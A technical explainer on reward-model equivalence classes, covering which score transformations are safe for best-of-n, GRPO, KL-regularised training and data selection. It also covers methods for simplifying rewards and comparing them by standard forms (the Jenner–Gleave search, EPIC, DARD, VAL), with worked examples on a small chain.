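| 4, 2, 0 (double) | Top response | 0.88 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
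| 8, 1, 0 (cube) | Top response | 0.999 | 1.40, −0.56, −0.84 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 |

**Best-of-n selection** allows the widest range of changes to the reward. A developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the choice unchanged, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt.

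Cubing is such a function, but it widens the gap between the top two scores from 1 to 7, which raises the predicted probability that people prefer the top response from 0.73 to 0.999. If people actually prefer it 73% of the time, the average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair rises from 0.58 to 1.88, while pairwise accuracy stays the same. So a simplified reward can match the original on every best-of-n choice and every accuracy benchmark and still poorly predict how often people will agree with its ranking.

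**Group-normalised training** appears in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.816, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a constant to the rewards moves the mean by the same amount, and multiplying them by a positive number scales the deviations and the standard deviation equally. Neither change affects the advantages, even if the constant and the multiplier differ between prompts. Training uses the same advantages at every step, so the entire run is the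 same, not just the policy it is heading toward.

Cubing the reward does change the run. The middle response had an advantage of 0, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Its advantage is now −0.56, so training discourages it. Whether rescaling the reward matters also depends on where the developer applies the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If the developer applies it after normalisation, doubling the reward still has no effect. If the developer subtracts it from the scores before normalisation, doubling the reward makes the penalty count for less, because the penalty doesn't double too.

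**KL-regularised training** maximises the average score minus a penalty for drift:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues use the known solution to this problem,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

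where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the three probabilities are in the ratio $e^2 : e : 1$, or about 7.39 to 2.72 to 1, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every score multiplies all three terms by $e^5$, and $Z(x)$ absorbs the factor.

Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the prompt shift is harmless anyway. It changes the objective by the average of $f(x)$ over prompts, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of all policies survives along with the best one. (It can still make training less stable.)

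Doubling the scores changes the policy here because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The policy moves further from the reference and picks the top response 87% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ as well restores the original policy. A simplified reward on a different scale is therefore still usable if whoever trains on it knows the scaling factor and adjusts $\beta$ to match.

The solution also shows what DPO does with the prompt shift. Solving it for the reward gives

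$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ takes far too much computation because it requires summing over every possible response. But $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves an equivalent reward. DPO fits the remaining term to people's comparisons, which trains the language model without a separate reward model. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the remaining term is 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, and the scores 7, 6 and 5 give the same three values. So each class of equivalent rewards has one member of this form, which depends on the reference policy and $\beta$.

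### Which differences between prompts cancel

Reward models give the same text different scores under different prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. For the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored every response under both prompts. They kept only the responses with no demographic wording to swap, so the reward model scored identical text both times.

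The scores were higher under the prompts that mentioned a white or male person, and the increase was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts. Group normalisation would have cancelled a prompt shift, which is an increase that is the same for every response. But the reward model's preferences *among* responses also depended on the demographic group in the prompt, and normalisation does not remove that dependence.

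If three responses score 2, 1 and 0 under one prompt and 7, 6 and 5 under its twin, training pushes the policy the same way in both cases. If they instead score 7, 5 and 6 under the twin, their advantages there are 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and the policy learns to avoid a different response depending on whom the prompt mentions. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours a warm tone for one group and a direct list for another.

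They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 1,000 steps, using ordinary GRPO and four modified versions. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of whether yes-or-no decisions change with the description of the person.

One modification penalised any gap between the average rewards under the two prompts of a pair. This penalty is unreliable because a prompt shift, which adds a constant to one prompt's rewards, changes the gap without changing the responses. Another modification avoided the problem by rewriting the responses to one prompt to fit the other (replacing "she" with "he", for example) and scoring both sets under the same prompt. Any shift then changes both averages equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Language-model judges rated this version highest for treating the groups alike in open-ended answers. The result is consistent with the argument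 about shifts, but it can't be attributed to them alone because the rewritten responses also gave the training a second source of reward for each answer.

### Selecting data across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores across thousands of prompts. This compares scores between prompts, so a prompt shift can change which responses are kept. Suppose a second prompt has responses with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The top three of the six responses have scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, so two come from the first prompt and one from the second. Adding 5 to the second prompt's scores makes all three come from the second prompt, although it doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

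The only changes that always preserve the selection are those that apply the same strictly increasing function to every score in the pool, regardless of prompt. Cubing every score therefore does not affect the selection, even though it changed the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much damage a shift can do. They took 378 prompts, each with four responses, from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 responses, and they kept the 454 with the highest scores. They measured the quality of the selection by its average human rating.

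They then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's general level from its scores. To get this estimate, they generated twelve new responses to each prompt with two small language models and averaged their scores. The subtraction is a prompt shift, so it kept the order of the four rated responses to every prompt. Someone simplifying a reward model might make the same change without thinking much about it.

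Selecting responses by the original scores gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Subtracting the prompt averages lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, half of the selected responses changed, and responses with an average rating of 3.31 were replaced by ones averaging 2.65. The subtraction also lowered the average rating by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, two commercial language models used as judges.

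Dividing the places among prompts better could also have achieved most of the remaining improvement. With the original scores, this could have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing the order of responses to any prompt. Perfecting the order within prompts too would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points.

The subtracted averages contained useful information even in the three models trained on comparisons, although Bradley-Terry training doesn't constrain those averages. These models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, more than the 0.07 to 0.15 lost by the three trained on individual ratings, which do constrain the level of each prompt's scores. A plausible explanation is that a network which has learned to recognise vague or mistaken answers gives them low scores under any prompt, so a prompt with four poor answers ends up with a low average.

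This may not happen on other data. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, almost none does, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores still lies between prompts. Most of the differences in score level between HelpSteer2 prompts therefore can't reflect quality as people rated it. Cut-off scores don't carry over well either. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

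The effect mostly went in the same direction on two other kinds of task. On instructions that a program can check, subtracting the averages lowered the selected responses' compliance rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it lowered the selected summaries' coverage of key facts for five of the six.

In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deliberately taught reward models the average rating of each prompt's responses. For a group of responses to one prompt, the squared error between scores and ratings splits into a part that measures errors in the differences between responses and a part that equals the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. They trained otherwise matched models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second part of the error. They used 5,239 prompts, two model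 sizes and five training runs for each version.

On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the models with shuffled averages did, and 0.12 points higher than the models without averages did. But the models without averages had the best pairwise accuracy (76.1%, against 75.3% with correct averages), so a developer who chose a data filter by its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks would have picked the worse one.

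These gains are in the ratings of the selected data, and the benefit to a model trained on that data is still unproven. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained language models on data selected with and without the prompt averages, and the judges had no preference between the results.

### Matching the change to the use

In the table below, "per prompt" means that the change can be different for each prompt.

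| Use of the score | Changes that are safe |
|---|---|
| Predicting how often people prefer one response to another | Shift per prompt |
| Pairwise accuracy, ranking within a prompt and best-of-n selection | Any strictly increasing function per prompt |
| Group-normalised training | Shift and positive scale per prompt |
| KL-regularised training with fixed $\beta$ | Shift per prompt |
| Ranking policies by their average score | Shift per prompt, and one positive scale for all prompts |
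| Selection across prompts | One strictly increasing function for all prompts |

Ranking policies by average score requires the same scale for every prompt, because two policies may be good at different prompts. If one policy gains a point on coding questions and another gains a point on recipes, tripling only the recipe scores puts the second policy ahead.

The classes for sequential tasks mostly fitted inside one another, so the smallest was always a cautious choice, but the classes for language models can overlap without one containing the other. A prompt shift is safe for KL-regularised training but unsafe for selecting data across prompts, while cubing the scores is safe for that selection but unsafe for the training. If a developer wants to use the same scores for both, the only change guaranteed to be safe is adding one constant to every score for every prompt.

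## Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

An equivalence class fixes which changes to a reward are safe, but it has infinitely many members, and someone has to choose which one to plot. Jenner and Gleave presented a method for making this choice at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021. The user decides what equivalence should mean and picks a cost $J$ that is low for rewards that are easy to read. An optimiser then looks for the equivalent reward with the lowest cost,

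$$r' = \underset{\hat r \,\sim\, r}{\arg\min}\; J(\hat r),$$

and the user plots $r'$ in place of the learned reward $r$.

### How the search works

If equivalence means potential shaping, searching over rewards amounts to searching over potentials. Jenner and Gleave represent the potential as a neural network $\Phi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and look for the parameters that minimise $J(r'_\theta)$, where

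$$r'_\theta = r + \gamma\,\Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s)$$

on a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$.

The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the cost on a batch of transitions. If a grid is small enough to list every square, a table with one number per square replaces the network.

The reward model can stay a black box throughout. If a transition contributes $f(r'_\theta)$ to the cost, the gradient of that contribution is

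$$\nabla_\theta f(r'_\theta) = f'(r'_\theta)\,\big[\gamma\,\nabla_\theta \Phi_\theta(s') - \nabla_\theta \Phi_\theta(s)\big].$$

The learned reward appears here only as a number inside $r'_\theta$, so the search needs gradients of only the cost and the potential. It doesn't need gradients of the reward model or access to its internals. The reward model could therefore be a decision tree, or a program on someone else's server that returns a score.

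$r'_\theta$ is a longer formula than the reward it replaces, because it consists of the original network plus a second one. Only its outputs on the chosen transitions are simpler, so the method depends on the plot and doesn't give the reader a short rule.

### What counts as easy to read

Jenner and Gleave try two costs. The sparsity cost is low when most rewards are near zero:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\; f\big(r(s,a,s')\big).$$

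The smoothness cost is low when consecutive rewards are similar, so that a reader can follow the trend over time:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\; f\big(r_t - r_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of transitions, and $f(x)$ is either $|x|$, which gives the *L1* version of the cost, or $\log(1+|x|)$.

The number of non-zero rewards would be a more natural measure of sparsity. But gradient descent can't minimise this count, because moving a reward closer to zero, say from 0.5 to 0.4, doesn't change it. Noise is another obstacle, since a noisy learned reward is almost never exactly zero anywhere.

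Minimising the two costs can produce very different versions of one reward. In the A-B-G chain from the discussion of sequential tasks, the direct route gives a reward of 0 for the first move and 1 for the second. With a potential of 0 at A and 0.526 at B, both moves give 0.474, so the reward is perfectly smooth along the route and the return is still 0.9. The reward now seems to be for steady progress rather than for arriving at G.

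Each cost captures only a sufficient condition for readability, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the best reward under each one, starting with the lowest-cost rewards if the costs are on a comparable scale. Someone who plans to use saliency maps might want a different cost that favours rewards depending on few features of the state, even if those rewards are rarely zero.

### Minimising the L1 cost by hand

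The A-B-G chain is small enough to solve on paper. It has five transitions, a reward of 1 for moving from B to G, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the potentials of A and B. The potential of G is zero because G is terminal. The sum of the absolute rewards after shaping is

$$C(a,b) = \underbrace{0.1|a|}_{\text{A to A}} + \underbrace{|0.9b - a|}_{\text{A to B}} + \underbrace{0.1|b|}_{\text{B to B}} + \underbrace{|0.9a - b|}_{\text{B to A}} + \underbrace{|1 - b|}_{\text{B to G}}.$$

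(The cost defined above is an average, which is this sum divided by five and has the same minimum.)

Hold $b$ fixed somewhere between 0 and 1 and raise $a$ from zero. The first term grows at a rate of 0.1, while the terms for the two moves between A and B shrink at rates of 1 and 0.9, so the total falls. Once $a$ passes $0.9b$, the term for moving from A to B starts growing and the total rises. The best choice is therefore $a = 0.9b$, which gives

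$$C = 0.09b + 0 + 0.1b + 0.19b + (1 - b) = 1 - 0.62b.$$

This falls until $b = 1$, after which $|1-b|$ grows again. Negative values of $b$ only increase the objective. The minimum is 0.38, at $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$.

These potentials are the highest returns available from A and B, so the search has found the shaped version from the earlier table, with penalties of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.19 for the three mistakes and zero for the two correct moves. Its L1 norm is 0.38, compared with 1 for the goal reward. Minimizing the L1 norm was meant to produce a sparse reward, but it has replaced a reward with one non-zero entry with a reward that has three.

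The simplest reward the search finds also hides the task's goal. As *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes, shaping with the optimal value function turns a one-step reward into the optimal *advantage*, meaning how far an action falls short of the best action in the same state. An auditor trying to identify the goal would be better off with the original reward.

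### Why a larger map can favour the goal reward

Adding states behind A, each with the option to wait or move in either direction, extends the chain into a corridor. To cancel the prize at G, the search has to raise the potential of B. It must then also raise the potentials of the states behind B, or incur a penalty for a sudden jump between neighbours. Each extra state adds more small penalties.

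With two states before the goal, the smallest L1 norm that can be reached by cancelling the goal reward is 0.38. It rises to 0.63 with three states, 0.86 with four and 1.06 with five. Leaving the goal reward in place gives a norm of 1, so it becomes the L1 minimum at five states. This threshold also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the small penalties are much smaller, and the goal reward becomes the minimum only once the corridor has 42 states.

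*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) gives a general theory of when this kind of search works. It studies how to correct errors in a transmitted message by minimising $\|y - Ag\|_1$, the sum of the absolute entries of $y - Ag$. The search on a small map has the same form, where $y$ holds the shaped rewards, $g$ holds the potentials, the matrix $A$ turns potentials into shaping terms, and $y - Ag$ is the simplified reward. The paper proves that the minimum recovers the sparse part of $y$ exactly if that part has few enough non-zero entries and a matrix derived from $A$ meets a technical condition, roughly that small groups of its columns are nearly perpendicular. In the paper's experiments with random matrices, recovery worked with up to about 34% of the entries non-zero when $y$ was four times as long as $g$.

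The theory makes success on larger maps plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A 10×10 grid looks favourable because it has about five transitions per square and only one rewarded square, but a shaping matrix is far from random, since each transition involves at most two states. Recovery fails on the A-B-G chain even though only one of its five rewards is non-zero.

### A cost closer to counting

In *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007) give a three-number example of the same failure. The sparse answer is $(0, 1, 0)$, but minimizing the L1 norm gives $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13)$, because its entries sum to two thirds instead of 1. They recommend the penalty $\log(1 + |x|/\epsilon)$, which gets closer to counting the nonzero entries as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. The table applies this penalty to the A-B-G chain.

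| Cost, summed over five transitions | Goal reward | Reward shaped by optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero rewards | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| $\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| $\log(1+\lvert r\rvert/0.01)$ | 4.62 | 7.70 |

The third row, with $\epsilon = 1$, is Jenner and Gleave's logarithmic cost. The logarithm is almost linear for rewards well below 1, so this cost behaves much like L1 and leads to the same reward. That may be why they found so little difference between the two costs in their grids. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the goal reward has the lowest cost overall.

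Dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying every reward by 100. So under the logarithmic cost, the advantages are simplest if the goal is worth 1 and the prize is simplest if the goal is worth 100, even though both rewards rank all policies identically. Jenner and Gleave keep the scale of the learned reward fixed, so the scale that training happens to produce can determine which version comes out as simplest. The L1 cost doesn't have this problem, because rescaling the reward multiplies every candidate's cost by the same factor.

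A small $\epsilon$ also makes the search harder. On the A-B-G chain with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the L1 solution, which is the reward shaped by the optimal values, is a *local* minimum. Any small change to the potentials increases the objective, so gradient descent that starts there gets stuck. Candès and colleagues warn that a small $\epsilon$ makes such local minima more likely. They suggest starting from the L1 solution, which worked well in their experiments but fails on this chain.

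### Recovering rewards shaped by hand

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards whose simplest form they already knew. They drew each 10×10 grid as a heatmap with five numbers per square, one for staying and one for moving in each direction. In the Goal environment, the reward was 1 on the top right square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it by shaping it with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), its negative, and random numbers. They also used shaping to disguise the reward in the Path environment, which favoured a particular diagonal route to the goal.

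Minimizing either cost recovered something close to the original reward in both environments. The search also removed the random potential, which had made the Goal reward especially confusing. The Path result is more informative because the original reward there isn't sparse. It still had a lower L1 cost than its shaped versions, so a sparsity cost can be useful even when no sparse equivalent exists.

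Adding shaping to a reward keeps it in the same equivalence class, so a perfect search would return the same simplified reward for every shaped version if the minimum were unique. We can therefore test the optimiser without knowing the true reward by adding random shaping to the learned reward, searching again, and comparing the results. Squaring the rewards instead of taking absolute values would make the minimum unique and give it an exact formula, as the next section explains.

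In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving. For two simple shapings, in which the potential was a linear function of the state, minimizing the logarithmic costs recovered the original reward exactly, up to a constant added to every reward. For a more complex shaping, the result was much simpler than the shaped reward but didn't fully match the original, and the L1 costs gave worse results.

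### Simplifying learned rewards

Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for both grids with two methods. The first, from Christiano and colleagues, trained the model on choices between clips, which a program made according to the true reward. The second, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a reward model to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy on that reward.

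The rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after the search. The goal was often somewhat easier to spot in the simplified reward than in the original, but neither was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

For mountain car, two reward models were trained on a simulated person's comparisons of clips. For the first model, the person judged clips by the true reward. For the second, the person used the true reward shaped with an optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for progress. The search simplified both models, especially the second, which had more shaping to remove. Sparsity worked better than smoothness, and noise remained in both plots.

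Jenner and Gleave judged all of these results by eye. They conclude that simplified rewards are "often significantly easier to understand", but they report no numerical score or user study. They also knew the true reward, and it is easier to recognise a familiar goal in a noisy heatmap than to discover an unknown one, as an auditor must. A feasible user study would show people the plots with and without preprocessing and ask them where the goal is, or which of two rewards contains a planted fault. Sanneman and Shah have run tests of this kind on simple explanations of linear rewards, according to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024).

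### Does leftover noise show a real error?

Jenner and Gleave's search produced clean plots when the input was a shaped version of the true reward. They argue that if a learned reward stays noisy after the same search, it probably isn't a shaped version of the true reward, and the noise is likely "an accurate depiction of errors in the learned reward". An auditor could therefore treat the remaining noise as evidence that the learned reward is faulty, not just hard to read.

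The argument is strongest for the grids. The hand-shaped rewards, which serve as a control, included random potentials, so the optimiser can evidently remove complicated shaping from a table. The L1 search on a table is also a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly, so anyone who doubts the optimiser can replace it. Theory also supports the argument for rewards learned from comparisons. In the ideal case, comparisons of fragments rule out shaping, so when the labels follow the true reward, a learned reward that differs from it by more than a constant results from too little data or poor training.

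With AIRL, by contrast, an expert who walks straight to the goal provides little evidence about the reward in the far corner of the grid. Noise in the learned reward there is a real difference from the true reward, but it comes more from missing data than from learning the task incorrectly.

The control is weaker for mountain car. The potential was a small neural network or a linear function, and the search fully recovered the true reward only when the shaping was linear. It didn't fully undo the third shaping, which is the most like what a learned reward might contain. A learned reward could contain shaping that is too intricate for a small network to copy, and the shaping left after the search would look like noise.

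The cost can also be misleading, because a learned reward is at best a simple reward plus shaping plus small errors everywhere. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* handles a similar mixture of a few large errors and many small ones by giving the small errors their own term. Jenner and Gleave's cost has no such term, so the potential partly fits the noise. In the corridor with five states before the goal, the goal reward has a cost of 1 and the reward shaped by the optimal values has a cost of 1.063. Adding an error of 0.005 to the rewards of the nine transitions that this shaping penalises changes these costs to 1.045 and 1.018, so the goal reward is no longer the minimum. A learned reward that is almost right can therefore produce a plot that does not show the goal.

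The most serious difficulty is the choice of transitions, which in mountain car came from the same expert driving that the plots show. Suppose the sampled states never repeat. Start at the end of each trajectory with a potential of zero and work backwards, setting

$$\Phi(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

Shaping makes every reward in the sample exactly zero. This works for any reward, including pure noise. On the A-B-G chain, if the sample contains only the direct route, potentials of 0.9 and 1 bring the L1 loss to zero and leave the plot blank.

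The car's position and speed vary continuously, so its trajectories almost never pass through the same state twice. A large enough potential network could then erase both the noise and the true reward from the plot by moving them to transitions outside the sample. Jenner and Gleave write that potential shaping likely cannot remove the leftover noise in mountain car. For the plotted transitions, that can only be true of potentials that a small network can represent. The amount of noise left in the plot depends partly on the size of the network, and a cleaner plot from a larger network would not mean a better reward.

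*Calculus on MDPs*, a follow-up by Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, provides the basis for a test that needs no search. Shaping changes the return by the same amount for any two-step routes with the same start and end, such as A-A-B and A-B-B, so the difference between their returns is the same for every reward in the class. Both routes return 0 under the goal reward and −0.09 after shaping by the optimal values. If a learned reward gives −0.09 for one and −0.05 for the other, no potential will turn it into the goal reward.

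When the true reward is known, as it was in all of Jenner and Gleave's experiments, one can compare these differences for the learned and true rewards across the whole map. Any disagreement is an error that shaping can't explain. If the differences agree everywhere, the two rewards differ only by shaping, provided that after any two moves from the same state, the agent can reach a common state in one more step. An open grid where the agent may stay put meets this condition, as long as no square ends the episode.

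Another useful control would be to add a known amount of noise to a shaped version of the true reward and check whether the search returns the true reward plus that noise. Jenner and Gleave mention adding noise to their hand-designed rewards but don't describe a result of this kind.

Even a real error in a learned reward may not change the best policy. If each of the five rewards in the A-B-G chain is off by up to 0.02, a plot of them will look speckled, but the direct route is still the best policy whatever the signs of the errors. Jenner and Gleave end by suggesting that reward learning often produces models "significantly different from the user's intended preferences". The plots support only the weaker claim that these particular models differ from the true reward by more than shaping. They don't show whether the difference would change an agent's behaviour.

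### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiments, a user study or a direct extension of the method to larger reward models, but surveys still describe it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the framework as a choice of equivalence relation and cost function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that characteristics of the shaped reward may also apply to the original model, because shaping preserves the optimal policy. This is true only of characteristics that shaping doesn't change. In the A-B-G chain, for example, the direct route beats waiting once by 0.09 under every version of the reward, but reaching G gives a reward of 1 under the goal reward and not under the version with the lowest L1 cost.

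Jenner and Gleave had hoped that partial knowledge of the environment would allow a larger equivalence class and so a simpler result. *Calculus on MDPs* rules out one version of this idea. Suppose an engineer knows that an agent on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. Potential shaping is still the only term the engineer can add to any reward without risking a change in the optimal policies. This result requires that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Jenner and Gleave then moved towards measuring distances between rewards, in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022).

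The same search appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where it serves to choose a reward during learning. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that explain an expert's policy $\pi$:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big] + \nu_t(s).$$

The function $\nu$ must be zero at the final step but is otherwise free. With $\Phi = -\nu$, the last two terms are the expected value of a shaping term, so choosing $\nu$ is like choosing a potential. The paper uses assumptions about sparsity and matrix rank to narrow the choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) looks for a reward that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives by the widest possible margin, with an L1 penalty to keep the reward sparse.

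These methods treat simplicity as evidence of what the expert wanted. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in one case, limiting the L1 norm of the recovered rewards brought them much closer to the expert's, and attributes this to sparsity. The assumption helps if the true reward is sparse but can mislead otherwise. Jenner and Gleave don't need it, because every reward in their class ranks policies the same way the learned reward does. They choose among these rewards only to make the result easier to understand.

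*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) adds shaping to a reward instead of removing it. Its potential is a linear or quadratic function of state features, simple enough to read directly. In a simulated taxi task, it made training more stable than a standard method did, and its weights identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal. Jenner and Gleave plot only the simplified reward, not the potential that the search removed. If that potential were as simple as the one in *VRAIL*, a reader could inspect it too and see what credit for progress the learned reward had been giving.

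## Computing a standard form and measuring the distance between rewards

Jenner and Gleave's search improves a reward step by step, and two runs can end with different rewards. A *standard form* instead comes from a formula that maps every member of an equivalence class to the same representative, much as reducing fractions to lowest terms turns 3/6 and 5/10 into 1/2. Two rewards are equivalent if their standard forms match, and if they don't, the distance between the forms measures how different the rewards are.

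### EPIC: removing shaping without knowing the dynamics

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) on the formula

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for random draws. $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from one distribution over states, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions. The user picks both distributions.

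Write $m(s)$ for the average reward on leaving state $s$, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over all states. The formula then reads

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

The two middle terms are potential shaping with $m$ as the potential, and they undo any shaping that $R$ already contains. Shaping by $\Phi$ lowers $m(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, up to a constant, so subtracting $m(s)$ adds $\Phi(s)$ back, and adding $\gamma m(s')$ removes $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The last term removes the leftover constants.

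In the A-B-G chain, suppose the reward depends only on the two states and the user draws A, B and G equally often. The average reward on leaving B is 1/3, the average on leaving A or G is 0, and the overall average is 1/9. The standard-form reward for moving from B to G is therefore $1 - 0.333 - 0.1 = 0.567$. The reward shaped by the optimal values gave 0 for this move, but its standard form also gives 0.567.

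EPIC needs the discount factor but no transition probabilities, so its standard form stays valid when the dynamics change. But it needs the reward for every pair of states, including transitions that never happen. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, count at least 10,000 pairs in a 10×10 grid, where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 transitions.

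This is a serious problem for a learned reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain nothing like it, so the network's score for it is arbitrary, yet EPIC averages that score into the standard form. Suppose a learned reward for the chain is correct on all five possible transitions but assigns 50 to the impossible jump from A to G. The reward for that jump can't affect any policy, but it changes EPIC's value for waiting at A from −0.1 to −6.8.

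### DARD: staying close to what can happen

Wulfe and colleagues' remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The formula still cancels shaping, and its first two averages involve only possible transitions. It requires a transition model, which the user may have to learn. It suits environments whose dynamics won't change much between training and use.

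The third average can include impossible transitions, because it pairs a successor of $s$ with a successor of $s'$. For the move from A to B, $S'$ can be A while $S''$ is G, so the formula still uses the reward for jumping from A to G. Wulfe and colleagues accept this, arguing that such pairs are much closer to possible transitions than EPIC's.

DARD can help to compare two rewards, but its output can fall outside the class, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants an equivalent reward to read or train on. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the third average depends on $s$ and $s'$ together, which no shaping term can do. In the chain, the routes A-A-B-G and A-B-B-G both have a return of 0.81 under the goal reward, but their returns under DARD's form are 0.43 and 0.33 if the user draws available moves independently and with equal probability.

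### Value-Adjusted Levelling

Skalse and colleagues propose a formula that removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. They call it Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$, computed with the same reward $R$. Any policy works, and one that acts at random is convenient.

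The average over $S'$ removes S'-redistribution, so the two equivalent rewards in the bridge example have the same standard form. The two value terms remove shaping, because shaping by $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$.

The result is the advantage of the action, or how much better the action is than what $\pi$ does on average in that state. For the chain with a random policy, $V^\pi(A) = 0.6$ and $V^\pi(B) = 0.733$, so the move from B to G gets $1 - 0.733 = 0.267$. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy, VAL gives the penalties of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.19 that the L1 search found. The VAL form of a class depends on $\pi$, so a comparison must use the same $\pi$ for both rewards.

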